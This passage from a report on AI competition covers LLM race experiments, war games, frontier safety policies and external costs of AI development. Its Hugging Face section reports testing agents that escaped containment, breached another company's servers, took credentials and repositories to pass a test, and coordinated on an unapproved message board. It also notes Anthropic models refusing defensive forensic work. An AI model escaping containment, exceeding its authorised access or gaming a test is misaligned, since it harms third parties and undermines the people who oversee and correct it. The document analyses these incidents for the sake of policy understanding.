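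### Seven language models in the same race

Language models are cheaper to use than human participants, and several teams have tried them as substitutes. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Domingos and Han, had seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the two-player race and compared the results with the human data. The comparison used 60 records of play for each model.

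Before interpreting these results, the researchers checked whether a model could follow the game. They put 685 questions to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. But it correctly worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time, updated it after a move 22 percent of the time, and calculated expected payoffs 17 percent of the time. A model can therefore produce a sensible-looking series of moves without correctly tracking who is ahead.

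The check does not show whether the other seven understood the game. Pham and colleagues did not give Claude Opus 5 the full set of questions, though it would probably do far better at this arithmetic than a model of Qwen's size.

The way the game was presented also affected play. In one test, unsafe play rose from 52 to 61 percent when a card spelled out the immediate consequences of each move, although the margins of error overlap. In another, Qwen never played unsafe at any risk level when the story was about technology, but did so up to a third of the time when the same game had a different story.

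Over the first five rounds, the seven models' average rates of unsafe play ran from 17 percent to 83 percent:

| Player | Unsafe moves, rounds 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's averages were close to people's, but people reacted mainly to the opponent's last move and GPT-5.4-nano did not. In a statistical model trained to predict each decision, that move carried 48 percent of the predictive weight for people and 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, whose choices were hard to predict from anything in the game. A rule that made rivals' conduct more visible might therefore change how people play but not how GPT-5.4-nano plays.

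Claude Opus 5's average is misleading in another way. It played unsafe in 33 percent of its decisions overall, but in nearly all of them when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost none when it was 90 percent. This is close to the best joint policy, since two reckless players out-earn two careful ones only when the risk is below about 13 percent. But the models were playing against copies of themselves. Two copies that reason alike can both choose restraint without having to trust each other, and rival companies don't have that advantage.

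People varied much more than most of the models did. Pham and colleagues found eleven typical patterns of play, which covered 87 percent of the records. The remaining 13 percent included about half of GPT-5.4-nano's records. People appeared in all eleven patterns, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's records fell into three. A simulation that used one model for every company would therefore miss the mixture of cautious and aggressive players that makes a real race hard to predict.

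Changing the prompt to describe a very risk-loving executive instead of a very cautious one also raised unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points among the models tested this way. People's measured appetite for risk had practically no connection with unsafe play. A model's behavior in a simulated race may thus depend heavily on whoever writes the prompt.

The results for larger races cover only the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 percent throughout. These results don't support a simple rule that more competitors mean more danger, but they are only weak evidence against it, because adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt.

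GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, playing unsafe in 33 percent of decisions in last place and 20 percent in the lead. When the prompt included a risk-loving executive, it played unsafe in 50 percent of decisions in last place and 63 percent in the lead. Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal is an artefact, because unsafe moves are faster and a player who makes many of them tends to be in the lead.

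### War games

War games give up experimental control for realism. Players take on roles, talk to each other and face surprises. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise, they represent governments, such as the US and Chinese governments, and developers, such as Alphabet and Baidu. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 of these games over four years. Facilitators can notice tactics that no payoff table would include. But they remember selectively and help shape the game, so their account is better evidence of how a race might unfold than of how often it would unfold that way.

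RAND, an American research organisation, runs shorter exercises for policymakers, researchers and people from industry. Girven reports 52 runs of nine crisis scenarios, each lasting two hours. In one scenario, Two Moonshots, China announces a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months, while an American company says it has already done so and asks the US government for help. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants often favoured capital investment and looser energy rules, and saw opportunities to give AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

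Participants in RAND's scenario responded to a rival's sprint mostly by looking for ways to go faster, much as the volunteers answered unsafe moves with unsafe moves. The scenario encouraged this, though, because it opened with a foreign challenge and a domestic request for support. RAND ran it six times, and a fairer test would include some runs in which China proposed a joint slowdown instead. The participants also had trouble judging whether either claim about AGI was true, and the need for credible technical verification came up across the six runs. The volunteers, by contrast, could always see their rival's exact position on the screen.

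### Do penalties deter?

Punishment works in Han and colleagues' simulations because it slows the offender down and others then copy whoever does better. A penalty that doesn't change the offender's habits may achieve much less. In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested such a penalty on language models in a simulated market, which is competitive but isn't an AI race. The models invested in internet memes, some of them harmful, and sometimes had to compete to survive. Moderators could remove harmful content.

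The ethical agents finished higher overall in the competitive tournaments despite their restraint. Having a meme removed did not deter the other agents, which kept choosing harmful memes at elevated rates in the rounds that followed. This may partly be a selection effect, because the agents most inclined to choose harmful memes are also the most likely to have one removed. A cleaner test would remove memes at random from equally harmful agents and compare their later choices.

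## Costs of AI development that outsiders have borne

In most of these models, one firm's choices can hurt people who have no say in them. Finding out whether that happens, and how much harm it does, requires looking at particular incidents.

An externality of AI development is an uncompensated loss to outsiders, less any benefit they get from the same activity. Some losses that people blame on AI are not externalities. A customer who gets bad advice from a chatbot can cancel the subscription, so the company loses something too. When data centres bid up the price of electricity, power stations gain much of what other buyers lose.

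### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could break into computer systems, with certain safeguards switched off to reveal their full ability. It meant to isolate the tests from the internet, but the models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. They were looking for material that would help them pass the test. OpenAI says in its technical report that between 10 and 13 July the models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, copied four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and some internal data.

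Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents for METR, working at OpenAI's premises over six days (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the summary in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), and some 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. But as Redwood Research notes, METR's agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behavior, so the investigation did not measure the damage.

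Hugging Face's own account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), describes staff working around the clock to rebuild machines and replace credentials, with help from outside forensic specialists. The company also advised its users to replace their access tokens, which passed a little of the work on to them. It rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*. The agents had scattered pieces of test code that looked like an intruder's hidden tools, and the team rebuilt any system it had doubts about.

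Another developer's safety measures made the clean-up harder. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. It then switched to a Chinese open-weight model (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). The agents also entered four accounts on four other services. JFrog, whose software the agents had exploited to escape, had to fix flaws it hadn't known about, though this made its other customers safer.

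Hugging Face's disclosure gives no dollar figure for any of these costs, but there is an estimate for OpenAI, which spent 3 million hours of chip time investigating the incident. In *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026), Forlini values that time at between $4 million and $15 million, though OpenAI may have taken it from its existing research budget. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a strong reason to restore its reputation.

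None of that spending compensates Hugging Face. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power for the Hugging Face community to build cyber defences, so the figure is not an estimate of the company's loss, as The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports. In September OpenAI promised $1 billion for cyberdefence, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that operators of essential American services come first. The outcome of a lawsuit would be uncertain, because the main US computer-crime statute requires intent and, according to law firms cited in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, no court has weighed how to establish intent when an AI program causes the intrusion.

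This is a clear externality of safety testing. OpenAI runs these tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. A test of dangerous abilities can endanger outsiders if the developer doesn't contain it, whereas the earlier theoretical models treat safety work as protecting everyone.

OpenAI had some warning before the breakout. On 27 June an alert led its staff to agents misusing an internal software store, and the staff on call advised that the test need not stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the store. OpenAI took it offline, made some fixes and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and the breakout began the next day. By OpenAI's account, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand what the agents' message board meant. The incident is good evidence of an externality but not of a race, because the quick restart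 could reflect either pressure from rivals or a simple misjudgement.

### Bug reports for volunteers

Models can also use the skills that got the agents into Hugging Face to find security flaws before criminals do. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives partner organisations access to its Mythos model to search important software for flaws. Anthropic also reports flaws directly to open-source projects, whose code anyone can use for free. The maintainers who check such reports and write the fixes are mostly unpaid volunteers, according to *Handling Your First GHSA*, a guide from Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that funds open-source security.

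*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports on a critical review of Anthropic's public ledger by the security company VulnCheck. The review counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Maintainers had fixed about 4 percent of the 5,083 flaws in these two groups. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower rate of 0.6 percent because it divides the 217 fixes by all 37,966 of Anthropic's findings, including those that maintainers hadn't been told about and so couldn't fix.

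Even that may be too low. In September, the ledger listed 202 fixes, while Anthropic's own dashboard listed 421. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, took the mismatch as a sign of careless records. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of VulnCheck's review, found some of the criticism justified and some based on a misreading of Anthropic's numbers. It also notes that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and quietly patch in their own products.

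The backlog of flaws reported but not marked as fixed rose from 2,096 to 4,866 between the September and November reviews, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15. Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches, so some fixes may be missing, but probably not enough to account for such a large difference.

Nobody seems to have measured how long the reports took to handle. If each of the 5,083 reports took four hours, the total would be about 20,000 hours, or ten years of full-time work. At $100 an hour, that would be $2 million, which is trivial for a frontier developer. The work is a greater burden for a volunteer who maintains a popular program in the evenings and can't charge anyone for the time.

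Whether a report helps or burdens a maintainer depends largely on whether it is right. A maintainer who learns of a real and serious flaw has more work to do, but the flaw was already there and an attacker might have found it first. A false alarm only wastes the maintainer's time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. VulnCheck counted 1,654 duplicates across the ledger. Anthropic's model also tended to overstate severity. In Garrity's review, it rated 91.5 percent of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent of the same flaws.

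The benefits are real but just as hard to total. Anthropic reports that a release from one partner, Palo Alto Networks, contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. These companies chose to take part and can pass the cost on to their customers. When a volunteer fixes an open-source program, all its users are safer, but few of them pay. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, which could mean that most were not worth attacking or that the fixes arrived in time.

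Preventing one serious attack could easily be worth more than $2 million, so the project probably does more good than harm, but the volunteers' unpaid work is still an external cost. The Open Source Pledge, a voluntary scheme, asks companies to give maintainers $2,000 a year for each developer they employ. It has raised $7.2 million, according to RedMonk's *Vlad Miricioiu on the Software Stewardship Lab* (2026), but companies that give nothing get the same software.

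Anthropic's 442 flaws are only about 0.5 percent of those published in 2026. Alpha-Omega's guide cites a count of 88,601 from all sources by 29 October, up 125 percent from the same date a year earlier. If AI tools caused much of that increase, restraint by one company would barely reduce the load on maintainers.

### Electricity bills and crowded websites

The dollar figures for electricity are much larger but harder to interpret. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states and Washington, D.C., holds auctions to ensure enough power stations will be available in future years. Its independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimated in 2025 that existing and expected data centres had added $9.3 billion to the cost of the auction for the year starting June 2025.

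Much of that $9.3 billion is a transfer from households and businesses to the owners of power stations. Economists call this a pecuniary externality, an effect on others that works only through prices, and they usually distinguish it from a true externality because it moves money around without destroying anything. The higher price also encourages companies to build power stations. Society as a whole has not lost $9.3 billion, though families still face bigger bills and a government may have good reasons to protect them. Data centres pay part of the sum themselves, and many of them do work unrelated to AI.

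Data centres impose true external costs when extra generation pollutes the air, or when regulators charge all customers for a power line that only a data centre needs. More demand can also lower bills by spreading the grid's fixed costs over more sales. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group found in 2025 that average prices tended to rise less between 2019 and 2024 in states where demand grew more. That period ended before the auction price took effect, so both findings can be right.

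Crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI training and other uses, create a clear externality by imposing costs on the websites they visit, but those costs are poorly measured. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that bots generated 65 percent of its most expensive traffic but only 35 percent of page views, because they fetch many pages that few people read. Donors pay for the servers, though the foundation can reduce or recover part of the cost by blocking some bots and selling a faster service to heavy users. Its figures are shares of traffic rather than dollar amounts, and they don't separate AI companies' bots from others.

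### Why small harms are a poor guide to large ones

The losses in these cases are far smaller than the catastrophes in the models. That isn't reassuring, because large harms are too rare to show up reliably in a short record. Suppose an activity has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. Its expected cost is $10 billion a year, but there is a 90 percent chance that ten years will pass without the disaster, and the record for those years would show only the small losses.

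A clean record is evidence against very high estimates of risk. If the annual risk were 50 percent, four quiet years would have only a 6 percent chance. But ten quiet years would rule out, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, only annual risks above about 26 percent. Even this assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year. AI models change, so the safety record of 2024's agents is weak evidence about agents that can escape a sealed test on their own.

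Extrapolating from the small incidents doesn't solve the problem either. In many kinds of accident, a few extreme cases cause much of the damage. Suppose that with each tenfold increase in harm, AI incidents at least that harmful become about 16 times rarer. The worst 1 percent of incidents would then account for 46 percent of the expected damage, and a list of 100 incidents would have a 37 percent chance of containing none of them. A slightly different pattern would change the 46 percent figure a great deal, and a list of 100 incidents is too short to show which pattern is right.

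The count of small incidents is unreliable because companies find more when they look, so a higher count may mean more danger or just better searching. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

Small harms can also make companies' incentives look better than they are. OpenAI could afford to investigate the Hugging Face attack thoroughly, and its coming share sale gave it a reason to. Such incentives would be far too weak for a disaster that cost much more than the company is worth.

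One can learn from a near miss by breaking a disaster into steps, as engineers do for nuclear reactors. To cause a disaster, an AI agent would have to escape, go unnoticed for long enough, reach something important and do serious damage. IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) quotes OpenAI as calling the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", and the attack became part of the case for a slowdown. It is strong evidence about the first two steps, because the agents escaped and OpenAI did not connect them with the attack until 20 July, a week after it had ended.

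It is much weaker evidence about the last step. The agents were trying to get test answers, and most of their 17,600 recorded actions failed. A Hugging Face employee told Forlini that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, they used a setting that only simulates the result. Developers can test containment and monitoring as often as they like, but they have no comparable evidence of what agents would do with control of a hospital or a bank.

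## How developers acted, and what they said they wanted, under competition

Some developers have put in writing what they will do if a competitor moves first. That makes company policies better evidence of how competition affects developers than OpenAI's quick restart of its cyber tests in July 2026.

### Safety pledges with an exit

A frontier safety policy lists the dangerous abilities a developer will test for and the safeguards it will have in place before it trains or releases a model with those abilities. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first such policy that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers that had published one.

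OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company lower its requirements for a kind of danger if another developer releases a system that poses that danger without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

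The clause drew criticism when OpenAI announced it (Fortune, 2025), but there is a reasonable argument for it. As in the stag hunt version of the three-firm example, the first firm to go ahead may do most of the damage. If a terrorist can already get help from a rival's unguarded model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent few attacks. But several companies can reason this way at once. If five companies each add one point of risk, judging it too small to matter, the total rises by five points. The promise to stay more protective than the other developer also requires little, because the clause applies only when that developer has been careless.

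When OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have reached the same level of danger. The three conditions apply to formal changes in OpenAI's requirements, not to this routine judgement. A competitor's careless release could therefore make safeguards look sufficient, and OpenAI would not have to announce it. OpenAI has reserved the right to do all this, but that is not evidence that it has done so.

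Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and had revised it three times by April 2026. The February 2025 version recommended some safeguards for the whole industry, on the grounds that they would do society little good unless every relevant company used them. It left open whether Google would adopt them if others did not. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis on Substack, reports that the April 2026 revision raised the security standard for models that criminals could misuse, but criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement. Competition continued throughout this period, so it evidently doesn't weaken every revision.

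### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic originally promised more than this. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk below acceptable levels. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund call this a commitment to pause.

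In February 2026 Anthropic split its *Responsible Scaling Policy* into two parts, the plans it expects to carry out whatever other companies do and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. The version in force from July (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this has not happened yet, so it changed the policy in anticipation. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

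This matches the economic theory closely, but a firm that had loosened its policy for revenue would also find it convenient to blame its rivals. Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low. Laboratory trials that might have shown the risk was high took so long that stronger models were available before they finished. Politics had turned against regulation. Some of the later safeguards might also be impossible for any company to achieve alone. RAND, for instance, describes security against top-priority operations by the most capable states as "currently not possible". A monopolist would face that last obstacle too, but it could wait without losing ground to rivals.

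A footnote in Anthropic's old policy already allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, on the ground that Anthropic's own model would then add little risk. Even so, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think the company broke its commitments. He also asks why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic could not.

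What remains is a set of commitments that depend on competitors.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly has the lead | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors at this level can show strong safety measures | Match or exceed their measures, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
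| The race is close and some competitors have weak measures | Nothing specific, though Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause |

The first two commitments apply only to what Anthropic calls highly capable models, roughly those that could replace all its researchers and research engineers or that double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic commits to the least in the last row, which is the situation that most models of the AI race describe.

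The second commitment resembles the conditional restraint that can sustain a slow pace in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. But it requires strong evidence about every competitor, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. A single careless competitor releases Anthropic from the commitment. If each of five competitors independently had an 80 percent chance of meeting the condition, all five would meet it only about a third of the time.

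### Promises that came due

A developer can keep a pledge with little effort until a model is powerful enough to trigger it. Anthropic reached that point in May 2025, when it turned on stricter safeguards against help with chemical and biological weapons, including classifiers, which are programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers. Anthropic kept its pledge, but only after relaxing part of it that same month. It narrowed the matching security standard, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Its reason was that the danger at this level came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and hardly at all from theft by a few employees.

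Testing times are another sign of how companies behave when safety slows them down. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's 2025 framework appeared shortly after reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews. According to the Financial Times, testers had about six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but only days with some models in 2025. OpenAI's framework gives a more innocent explanation, which is that the company was releasing models more often and so relied more on automated tests, with slower expert studies as an occasional check. Automation can shorten a test without making it worse, but it can't speed up a laboratory trial with human volunteers.

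Safety documents have also come late. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card, which describes the model's tests and limits, weeks later. Google called the March version experimental, but the public was already using it, so the label made little difference to the risk to users.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies against the eight voluntary commitments the companies had made to the White House in 2023. They wrote a detailed rubric and awarded points for conduct the companies publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was just over 50 percent. For protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17 percent, and 11 of the companies scored zero.

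These scores measure disclosure as well as conduct, and a company has good reasons not to disclose its security arrangements. The theory of externalities also does not easily explain the low score for security. A developer's weights are among its most valuable property, so it should want to protect them for its own sake, at least against thieves who would compete with it.

### The race to the top

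Competition might also raise standards. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains how Anthropic's "Race to the Top" is meant to work through hiring. When a candidate joins because of some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done this, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He describes similar effects through customers and the press. Hiring could work even when customers don't notice a practice, because developers compete hard for skilled researchers, who can judge practices that customers can't.

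Some of the copying is documented. OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that two of its internal safety reports parallel Anthropic's, and that its criteria for choosing which dangers to track draw partly on Meta's. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own, though Google DeepMind's came eight months later. Some companies have also built classifiers like Anthropic's to block help with biological weapons.

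It is harder to tell how much Anthropic's example contributed, since METR had proposed such policies to the whole industry and governments were asking for them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, days after Google DeepMind published its framework, 16 companies promised to write one. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require them, and Anthropic thinks the voluntary policies helped inform those rules. If so, that may be the most important effect of its example, since laws also bind companies that aren't concerned about their reputation with job candidates.

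The commitment to halt development was the most expensive practice, and it spread in a weaker form. OpenAI promises to stop developing a model that reaches its "Critical" level of danger until it has specified adequate safeguards, but the clause about careless rivals also covers that level. Companies may have copied reports and screening programs more readily because they cost much less than a halt.

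There is less evidence of companies holding back when it meant a large sacrifice. Amodei says Anthropic has given up revenue or part of its lead many times, but the company describes the cost of its May 2025 safeguards as reasonable. In a better-known earlier case, Anthropic says it had a working version of its chatbot Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. Holding Claude back lost Anthropic the chance to be first and delayed the public's access to chatbots by a few months at most.

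Amodei acknowledges a tension in the strategy, since a company at the front has more influence over others but speeds up the whole field by getting there. An outsider would need to know both effects to judge whether Anthropic has made AI safer on balance, and it is much easier to count the safety practices other companies have copied than the months by which Anthropic has accelerated the field.

### Who controls the company

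Some of the pressure to hurry comes from shareholders, and Anthropic has an unusual arrangement that limits their power. Fortune described it in October 2026, when the company filed to sell shares to the public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. A single share, which the seven co-founders hold through a company, carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else, so public shareholders will have almost no control. The founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which they can do without losing that vote.

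This should protect Anthropic from investors who want to replace a cautious board, but it offers less protection from other pressures. The company still needs customers, and if it needs more money for chips, it must persuade someone to provide it. A founder who gives away his equity can also still want to win, and if he distrusts his rivals, he can have a great deal of what *Racing to the Precipice* calls enmity.

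The trust was already in place when Anthropic changed its safety policy. Under the current rules, the board approves such changes "in consultation with" the trust, so the trustees can't veto them directly, although they can choose different directors. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trustees the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. This helps them find out about problems but doesn't let them stop a model's release. The trust's power over the board has no end date but can be amended.

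OpenAI's history shows how formal control can fail. In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The board had accused him of a lack of candour, not of going too fast, so the episode did not directly test whether a board could slow a company down. Still, directors who tried to do so would face the same pressure from staff, many of whom own shares and could work for a competitor.

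### Do developers want to be held back?

The collective-action explanation assumes that firms would prefer to slow down if their competitors did too. Matthew Barnett, who co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, disputed this in May 2025 on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. He was replying to Nate Sharpe's *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?* (2025), which describes the race as a coordination problem.

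Barnett argues that a developer can't push the risk of extinction onto others the way a factory dumps waste on people downstream, because its own engineers and investors would die too. The main benefits of AI, such as higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, are also widely shared, so a lab acting in its own interest already takes into account much of what matters to society. On this view, any apparent race between labs comes from their disagreement about how much growth is worth and how quickly the danger rises. Better evidence would slow down any lab that had underestimated the risk, while a rule applied to all of them might only delay the benefits.

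His argument is stronger than it first appears, because although a company would bear only a tiny part of the world's loss in a catastrophe, it also keeps only a small part of the value it creates. Its incentive to move faster depends on how the two shares compare. Suppose moving faster is worth 100 to society and adds an expected loss of 200. A firm that receives 1 percent of the benefit and bears 1 percent of the loss gains 1 and loses 2, so it holds back, which is also the better outcome for society.

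The contest effect changes this balance. If moving faster also takes a prize worth 3 from rivals, the firm gains 4 and loses 2, so it goes ahead. The prize adds nothing to society's total because the rivals lose what the firm wins. Barnett supports his case with a model by the economist Chad Jones, in which a social planner weighs economic growth against the risk of extinction. That model has one decision-maker and no rivals, so it can't show whether rivalry matters.

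Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, challenged Barnett's description of what developers want. In *All of CarlShulman's Comments + Replies*, he pointed to Elon Musk and other leaders who want to reach AGI before people they distrust, and recalled that OpenAI grew partly out of Musk's fear of Google's leaders. Barnett answered that Musk is unusual, and that Sundar Pichai of Google and Satya Nadella of Microsoft are conventional chief executives who want profit and market share. But an ordinary profit motive is enough to create a contest, because a company that comes second can lose much of its market.

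Barnett conceded in a later reply that a slight lead could make the difference between enormous profits and bankruptcy, and that labs may take more risk as a result. He defended a narrower claim, that the best pace for society is not much slower than the present one. He argued that export controls, tariffs and perhaps future regulation can slow AI down, and that the politicians behind them gain credit while the whole world shares the losses. He could be right, since pressure to move too fast and pressure to move too slowly can cancel out. But export controls mostly hold back Chinese companies and do little to slow a race among American ones. The narrower claim also depends on how dangerous AI is, which was the original disagreement.

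Barnett argued that labs that felt trapped would move as fast as they could while lobbying for rules to slow everyone down, and he knew of no such lobbying. But a firm that lobbies for a slowdown must spend its own money and annoy its own investors, while its competitors share the benefit. Olson's theory predicts too little lobbying under those conditions, even if every firm wants the rule.

Shulman's view also implies that the test should come later. He thinks that most leaders who expect to build AGI would like a year or two for safety work just before they reach it, if competition allowed, and that hardly any want a permanent ban. Such leaders would have had little reason to ask for a general slowdown in early 2025. Barnett also wrote before the July 2026 statement by AI company staff and the endorsements that followed in September, which look more like the behaviour he said was missing.

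Amodei's public position fits Shulman's account fairly well. He calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he now wants legislation that would include speed limits. His support for such legislation is an imperfect test of his sincerity, because a company near the front may also benefit from a rule that keeps every company in its current position.

Someone can want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do it alone. Shulman opposes the United States pausing alone because that would narrow its lead over China and leave less time for safety work when it matters most. A forum user called Larks replied that the other country might gain a large enough lead to be careful, might pause as well, or might slow down because it had been copying the leader. Shulman accepted that the last effect was partly real, but still expected the gap to close, and expected most of the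 slowing to come early, when it would do less good. Anthropic's case against pausing alone depends on similar guesses about its competitors.

### What 272 experts expected

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 risks. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. One risk was "competitive dynamics", defined as developers or states racing for advantage, "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems".

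On average, the experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6 percent chance (margin of error 12.0 to 21.6 percent) of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took new precautions. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, which would be far less severe than the disasters in the theoretical models.

With "pragmatic and cost-effective" precautions, the figure for racing fell by more than half, to 7 percent. The figures for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks fell by a little over 40 percent. The experts apparently thought racing was easier to reduce than those two dangers, as one would expect if firms would welcome a common rule. But the survey did not define the precautions, so some experts may have imagined an agreement to end the race and others a few extra tests.

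The panel was not a random sample, since participants rated only risks on which they claimed expertise and some had nominated themselves. Saeri and colleagues warn that such people may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Many of the study's co-authors also took part as experts. One co-author is The Anh Han, whose simulations helped to establish the idea of a race, so the survey is not fully independent support for those models.

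The experts' vulnerability ratings bear on Barnett's claim that developers share the danger. The experts typically rated developers 3 or 4 out of 5, and users and the affected public 4 or 5. The theory of externalities predicts a difference in this direction, but the difference is modest, and a five-point scale can't show how much of the total loss a company would bear.

The study did not cover whether AI should develop more slowly. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences and found them divided over whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. They were not a sample of frontier company staff, but their disagreement gives some support to Barnett's view that the dispute is partly about facts and values.

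### How firms would behave without rivals

None of today's frontier developers has worked without competitors, so nobody can observe what they would have done alone. A monopolist might also shorten its tests to earn revenue sooner, and a founder who expects AI to cure diseases might hurry for that reason. Comparing companies doesn't isolate the effect of competition, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google differ in their owners and their beliefs about risk as well as in their competitive positions.

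Changes within one company are more informative. OpenAI reportedly spent months testing GPT-4, when it had a clear lead, and days testing some later models, when it no longer did, as the theory predicts. But over the same two years, it also automated more of its tests and began releasing models more often.

Anthropic's promise to delay its most capable models if it gains a clear lead could one day provide a better test of how competition affects developers. If Anthropic slowed down when it was ahead and sped up again when a rival approached, without changing its view of the danger, competition would be the likely cause. But Anthropic decides for itself whether it has a clear lead, and a company that didn't want to delay could usually name a competitor close behind.

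## The 2026 attempt to slow down together

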